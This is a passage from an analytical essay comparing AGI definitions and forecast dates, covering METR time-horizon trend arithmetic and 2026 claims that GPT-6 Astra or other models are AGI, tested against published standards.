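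Neither AI Impacts' definition nor the Forecasting Research Institute's separately requires the ability to learn, so a developer could in principle satisfy either by training a system in advance for each job. In practice, a system doing every task in every workplace would probably need to learn on the job, for the reasons Patel gave, but the definitions test this only indirectly.

A single forecaster's dates can also differ for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately forecasts the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. The middle estimate for when AI will be able to do these jobs is therefore 2034, but the estimate for when it will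 be doing half of them is somewhere in the 2040s.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Learning clause | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, including a video game | Yes, for the game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, including building a model car | No | November 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 |
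| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Better and cheaper than people at every task | No | 2047 in the 2023 survey; 2042 in the 2026 survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than the 90th percentile at most or all non-physical work | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Better and cheaper than people in every occupation | No | 2116 in the 2023 survey |

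None of these dates is for the do-or-learn definition, but its date can still be compared with some of them. If every system that crosses line A has also crossed line B, a consistent forecaster can't expect B to be crossed later than A. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to be better and cheaper than people, while the do-or-learn definition only requires that a system can do the work or learn it within the budget. The do-or-learn definition should therefore be met no later than high-level machine intelligence, unless some task outside work, such as comforting a friend, delays it.

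Some people can meet all the conditions of the general question, so a system that satisfied the do-or-learn definition could learn to meet them too. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect a system to meet those conditions before do-or-learn AGI arrives, or soon after. This reasoning applies only to forecasts made by the same person, so a date of 2030 from volunteers on a website and a date of 2042 from a survey of researchers do not imply that do-or-learn AGI will arrive between the two.

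### Moving a line along a trend

If two forecasters rely on the same trend, we can work out how much later it will reach a stricter line. The most popular trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes, but it fails about half of such tasks.

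Suppose the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months. After t months it will be:

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)**

It therefore reaches a line at length L after D × log₂(L/H₀) months. A line k times higher takes D × log₂(kL/H₀) months, and the difference between the two is:

**Delay = D × log₂(k)**

The delay does not depend on H₀, so forecasters who disagree about how good today's models are can still agree on the delay if they expect the same doubling time.

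One forecaster might define AGI using tasks that take a person eight hours, or a working day, while another might use tasks that take 167 hours, or roughly a working month. The second line is about 21 times higher, or 4.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and most later estimates are close to four months.

| Line moves from 8 hours to | Delay if D = 4 months | Delay if D = 7 months |
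|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 7 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17.5 months | 31 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 32 months | 56 months |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody has shown that the trend continues to tasks that take a person a working month.

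The formula also works for a stricter pass mark. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, requiring 80% is the same as multiplying the line by five. That delays the forecast date by about 9 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one.

On a steady exponential trend, then, even large changes in the line move the date by only a few years, so people who expect the fast trend to continue can reasonably care less about definitions than people who don't. The trend can't account for the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates. At seven months per doubling, that gap is 118 doublings, so full automation would have to be more than 10³⁵ times as hard as high-level machine intelligence.

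### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, moving from 8 to 167 hours takes about 15 months instead of 17.5. If each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the move takes about 21 months.

These differences are small at first but grow with the height of the line. In the accelerating case, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 months. Every finite line would be crossed within that time, so choosing a higher one would hardly matter. In the slowing case there is no such limit, and a very high line could be decades away.

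In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described a serious weakness of their own forecasts. The predicted date can change enormously depending on whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as developers use more computing power and better methods, and people disagree strongly about whether it will.

Lifland and colleagues also had trouble placing the line on METR's scale. They were forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows which time horizon this corresponds to, so there is no known value of k to put in the formula. They weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

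They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at the companies that build it. If engineers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, they track the extra 0.2, because a speed of 1 means AI gives no help. They estimate how quickly this extra part doubles and continue the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. If that level were five times normal speed, the extra part would have to grow from 0.2 to 4, a little over four doublings. This measure is closer to what they want to forecast, but someone still has to decide how large a speed-up is equivalent to replacing the engineers.

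A missing ability can also make a forecast wrong. A line is reached only when the last of its requirements is met, and a trend in software tasks doesn't measure abilities that those tasks don't need. Suppose the trend reaches day-long tasks in January 2028 and month-long tasks in June 2029, but month-long work also requires continual learning, which doesn't arrive until 2035. The gap between the two lines is then at least seven years instead of 17 months. Astral Codex Ten lists this possibility among the reasons AGI might come late.

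The do-or-learn definition is especially prone to this problem because it covers so many abilities. A forecaster who uses METR's trend on timed software tasks to predict when AI will meet the definition is assuming that progress on those tasks will also make AI able to do or learn plumbing and the saxophone, or that AI will gain those abilities sooner in some other way.

### Differences that wording doesn't explain

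The forecasts in the table also come from different people at different times, which can move the dates more than any definition does. Past forecasts on the weakly general question show how much timing matters, because the question's conditions have stayed broadly the same. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the first three dates below.

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
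|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median came forward by 24 years between 2020 and 2023, although the test had hardly changed. January 2026 then passed without a system being accepted, and by that June Metaculus showed that the median had moved back by more than two years. Between July and October 2026, it came forward by almost a year, and the general question's median came forward by almost two. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those three months, which may be part of the reason.

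A 2023 survey and an October 2026 forecast reflect different knowledge as well as different definitions. The three years between them explain part of the 17-year gap between AI Impacts' 2047 and Metaculus's 2030, but the later AI Impacts survey brought its date forward by only five years, so timing can't explain most of the gap.

Forecast dates also depend on who answers. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Impacts used the same label and got 2047. Epoch AI describes its respondents as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, though it admits this is an oversimplification. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes,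 like human extinction. People with these views may be more likely to enter a forecasting survey about AI, so their dates don't represent the whole field. But their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, so they weren't simply overexcited.

The method of summarizing forecasts can also change the date. Manifold's copy of the general question has the same conditions as the original but displayed an expected year of 2036. An expected year is an average, so a small chance of AGI in the 2090s makes it much later but barely changes the median. That market also had only about two dozen traders.

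Some groups also have better records than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd himself. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

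This is a reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are too late, and changing the definition would not remove it. But 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast about 2050. A panel can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform the best tenth of professionals in the last few occupations.

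## Testing the claims that AGI has arrived

Some people think AGI already exists. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time qualified as AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen said the same of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, without proposing a test. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current systems have human-level intelligence. They started from the informal idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

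Agüera y Arcas explained his reasoning to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them about anything. Developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world.

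He is right that those models weren't narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but attempting every task isn't the same as being able to do it. An early chatbot would attempt a tax return or a legal brief and usually get it wrong. Under the do-or-learn definition, that counts as a failure unless the chatbot could have learned to get it right.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has announced at least twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved it. According to R&D World, his test was whether an AI agent could create an app that goes viral and is worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

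Building a billion-dollar company is far too hard to be a test of human-level ability, since almost nobody has done it. The test is also too easy, because a single lucky success would be enough to pass. Suppose a system runs 100,000 agents that each launch an app, and each app has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a billion dollars. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, so the system would probably pass even though nearly all of its attempts failed. A successful app would also be weak evidence that the same system could learn Finnish or bookkeeping.

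On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited the new model. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, said that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

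The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and his post promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist also has a stake in Astra's success, but called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang's incentive is a good reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

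### Brockman's "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

He didn't specify which definition he meant. Earlier in the year, though, he had described the AGI he expected. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", and that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He thought its performance would still be uneven, but that even its weakest results would reach that level. This is fairly close to the doing clause, but limited to computer work.

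### The replies

Marcus said that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance, according to the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. But he judged it against ten tasks that he had drawn up in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Roytburg mentions three of them: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight or more of the ten would be strong evidence that a system's intelligence was general.

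The tasks differ widely in difficulty. Most teenagers can follow a comedy and pick up a video game, but very few people could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay even after years of training. The screenplay belongs in T if T contains every task that at least one person can do. If T contains only what a typical adult could learn, the screenplay should come out, and failing to write one shouldn't count against a system. The pass mark of eight partly deals with this, since a system can skip the two hardest tasks.

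It isn't clear how many of the ten tasks Astra can do. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a secondhand summary, reports that Marcus counted only one or two but doesn't give his reasons. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results at least suggest it could make a good attempt at the video game.

ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test provided the most striking evidence for the claims, declined to call Astra an AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, agreed. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He added that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

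Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind evidently doesn't think AGI has arrived either, because in October he predicted it would arrive in 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, lists the problems he named in April as unsolved, including continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning. His forecast has moved quickly, though, since in December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

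Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looked for a reaction in the financial markets. He told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too much else. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. He considers interest rates a better guide, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. As a rule of thumb, he says, each percentage point of extra economic growth adds about one point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates would be somewhere near 10%, and they are far below that. Halperin also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

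This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic explosion, but only weak evidence about whether Astra is an AGI. Investors can be wrong, and a system that can learn any job might still be too expensive, too restricted or too little trusted to transform the economy soon.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, took the claims more literally and compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

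The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. There was much less direct evidence for Astra than its publicity suggested. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could only cite results from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had tested Astra on reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, but nobody had directly tested it on several other signs of general intelligence that researchers have proposed.

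The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Around the time of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. A company could own one system that proves theorems, another that drives cars and a third that runs a warehouse without any of them being an AGI.

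### Musk's claim in November

The same mistake is easy to make with the latest claim. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista noted that he didn't say which system he meant, and his post contained no specific evidence.

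NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's reply. He complained about self-driving cars and said that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Another user objected that driverless cars better than human drivers already carry paying customers. That may answer LeCun's complaint about driving, but it doesn't support the case for Claude, since the cars run on different software.

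The proof, if correct, is a remarkable piece of mathematics. But it is one result in one field, produced in collaboration with a professional mathematician, so it provides very little evidence about whether Claude could learn other work, such as running a kitchen.

### Astra's results on computer work

OpenAI's launch results for Astra include three tests that resemble ordinary work on a computer. The best documented is OSWorld 2.0, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues designed because they thought earlier tests of computer use were too simple and short to reveal what the best systems can't do (*OSWorld2.0*, 2026). Its 108 tasks use professional desktop software and 31 websites (Snorkel AI, *OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task (Epoch AI, *OSWorld 2.0*).

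Each task has many checkpoints. The stricter of the two scores counts only tasks on which the system passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

When a test gives partial credit, two systems can get the same score even if one finishes many tasks and the other finishes none. A system that completes 73 of 100 tasks and makes no progress on the other 27 scores 73%, as does one that gets 73% of the way through every task. An employer could give the first system real work to do, but would have to complete all 100 tasks the second one started.

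Astra's result could come from either pattern or anything in between. But the share of tasks it finished can't be higher than its partial score, so it left at least 27% of them unfinished, and probably much more. The best system in Yuan and colleagues' paper, which came out before Astra, finished only 20.6% of the tasks.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What is known about human level |
|---|---|---|---|
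| OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 72.6% | 65.7% | Skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task; no success rate found |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | No baseline found |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | No baseline found |

Without human scores, these percentages are hard to interpret. A score below 100% can be far above what people manage, so 59.3% isn't necessarily a bit more than halfway to human level. Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many fields, and hardly anyone would get close to that alone. On the other hand, 41.4% on AutomationBench's routine office tasks might be well below what people manage. To find out, someone would have to give the same tasks to a sample of office workers.

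In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

### Applying the do-or-learn definition to Astra

The table below applies two readings of the definition to Astra. On the strict reading, Astra must be able to do or learn every task a person could, including physical ones. It must also manage its own learning and retain what it learns for about as long as a person would. On the lenient reading, it only has to match a typical adult on most computer-based tasks. Testers count its harness as part of the system and allow it the kinds of help that human learners get.

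| | Evidence | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing computer work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (partial score), 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not met; it leaves tasks unfinished, and no published result shows that it could learn them | Probably met |
| Doing physical work | None in OpenAI's launch results | Untested | Excused |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | Up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Untested beyond grid games | Met |
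| Keeping what it learns | A note-taking feature, but no test over weeks or months | Untested | Untested, though plausible for anything it can write down |
| Learning without help | Worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions | Untested for choosing what to learn and judging its own work | Met for the games |
| **Overall** | | **Not shown to be an AGI** | **An AGI, if its notes work over months** |

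The lenient verdict on computer work is a judgement, because the human scores are missing. According to Axios, OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build an animated car transmission in design software and fill out a draft tax return. Very few adults could do all three. However, OpenAI chose those examples, and Axios cautioned that it is not yet clear how well Astra handles such work in practice without critical errors.

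Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a feature relevant to retention. When the context window fills up, Astra can keep notes that carry over to the next one, and it can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. This should reduce the problem Patel had with Claude Code, whose summaries omitted the reasons for a change. But OpenAI described the feature as experimental at launch, and its description doesn't show how well the feature works. A test would be to teach Astra a firm's procedures in one month and check in the next whether it still followed them.

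Four of the five strict verdicts are wholly or partly "untested" because nobody has run the right experiment. Astra might pass if someone did. For example, with a capable robot body, it might learn to make coffee in an afternoon.

### One change at a time

Most of the disagreement about Astra could come from a single choice of reading. Here is what happens to the lenient verdict if a tester makes one of its conditions stricter and leaves the rest alone:

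| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | An AGI, if its notes work over months |
| Include physical work | Unknown |
| Require every computer task instead of most | Not shown to be an AGI |
| Judge the model without its stored notes | Not an AGI |

The last change definitely rules Astra out because a model with fixed weights loses what it learned when the session ends. Under the other two, proper testing might show that Astra qualifies.

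Turning the strict reading's "no" into a "yes" is much harder. If we excuse physical work, Astra still leaves computer tasks unfinished. If we count its notes instead, physical work remains untested, because nobody has tried Astra on a robot. The only single change that could produce a "yes" is reading "anything" as "most things". Astra could then qualify even if it failed at plumbing, the saxophone and any job that needs a year's memory. Whether it would qualify depends on how the tester counts tasks, because physical work might be a third of the list or two-thirds of it.

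So the reading of "anything" matters most. The definition's wording is also clearest on this point, since "anything" doesn't normally mean "most things". Someone who calls Astra an AGI on the lenient reading may have a sensible definition, but it isn't the do-or-learn definition as worded.

### A newer model

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, described several weeks' worth of ambitious tasks he had given to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than Astra. Unlike Huang and Brockman in September, he began with a definition: an AGI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable is "almost" an AGI.

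One of his trials is good evidence of learning, because a person who did the same thing without help would certainly have taught herself something. He had a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, and as far as he could tell there were no public instructions for reprogramming it. Fable figured out how its lights and joystick worked by studying the software of two existing apps for the device, and it produced six playable games on the first try.

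Fable was much weaker at judging its own work. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and its readings of the poems ignored what Auden himself had written about them. Fable didn't notice any of these problems, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. It also wrote an economics paper that he thought was better than he'd expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything.

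Mollick tried something like Huang's test on a small scale. He told Fable to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick called off the launch because he worried that customers would pay for something that was no good, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business.

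One person ran these trials without a human comparison group, so they can't replace the benchmark results for Astra. If the table covered Fable instead of Astra, the trials would strengthen the row on unfamiliar tasks but wouldn't fill in the rows on physical work or on keeping a skill for months. They also suggest that learning without help is still a weak point.

### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The accusation has some basis in history. Musser describes how, after each advance in chess, Go or conversation, the field redefined what set people apart from machines. Sceptics answer that AI companies are now lowering the standard until their products meet it.

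Changing a test isn't always cheating. Researchers had a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after Deep Blue, for example. It is more suspicious if somebody changes a standard just as a system is about to meet it. We can check for this by looking at standards that people published before Astra:

| Standard | Published | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin: solves varied complex problems and learns to solve new ones | 2007 | Arguably |
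| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 2018 | Not shown |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: does things that nobody directly trained it to do | 2023 | Yes, as did earlier models |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent level | 2023 | Unknown without a sample of skilled adults |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | 2024 | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 out of 100 | 2025 | Not if its weights are fixed and its notes don't count |
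| Huang: a billion-dollar company | March 2026 | Not so far |
| Brockman: almost any intellectual task on a computer | Early 2026 | Not shown |

The ten tasks Marcus now relies on are about 20 months older than Astra, and they came before the well-educated-adult definition he co-wrote with Hendrycks. Roytburg presents the tasks as a way to make that definition more concrete, which might suggest that Marcus added them later. Marcus can fairly be accused of picking between two published standards, but Astra hasn't been shown to meet either, so the choice doesn't affect his conclusion.

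The charge fits Ben Goertzel somewhat better. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His 2007 definition doesn't mention one. A human-level AGI also wouldn't need to do anything Goertzel couldn't, and he should accept this, since he has always distinguished AGI from superintelligence. He could reply that learning to solve really new problems requires creativity. That would be a reasonable reading of the 2007 wording, but stricter than most readers would have taken from it.

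ARC Prize openly replaces its tests whenever AI systems master them. But its definition of AGI hasn't changed since it released ARC-AGI-3, when it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Its next test may be more open to criticism. Ordinary members of the public could solve its earlier puzzles, but ARC Prize is now considering how to test self-improvement and open-ended innovation. If hardly any human testers can do the new tasks, failing them won't show that a system falls short of human ability.

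Todd, a sceptic, kept the standard for AGI separate from the evidence. Before Astra's release he listed four prominent definitions, then gave examples of why the models of the time didn't meet them. They couldn't beat *Pokémon* games that children finish, they often failed at simple web navigation, and they were bad at running a vending machine when someone was trying to scam them. GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished a *Pokémon* game. Todd could drop that example now without changing his standard, because it was only evidence that the models didn't meet the definitions.

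The counter-charge is stronger, at least against the two executives. Huang set a test in March but didn't mention it when he declared again in September that AGI had arrived, and there is no sign that Astra has built a billion-dollar company. Brockman said earlier in the year that AGI would handle almost any intellectual task on a computer. OpenAI's own results don't show that Astra can do this. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and left at least a quarter of the OSWorld tasks unfinished. Brockman also didn't use the definition in OpenAI's charter, published eight years earlier.

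Agüera y Arcas has kept to the low standard he set in 2023. Much the same is true of the research firm Forrester, which forecast that a first stage of "competent AGI" would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* announces that this is now happening. But a system at this stage works within a specific domain, under close supervision, and can identify gaps in its knowledge without reliably filling them. A person who could never fill the gaps in her knowledge couldn't learn a trade, and a system with the same limitation would fail the learning clause.

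With so many published standards, people on either side of the debate over whether AGI has arrived can wait for a new model and then pick the standard that gives the answer they want. Marcus and Brundage avoided this by making a bet and agreeing in advance on the ten tasks, the pass mark of eight and a deadline at the end of 2027.
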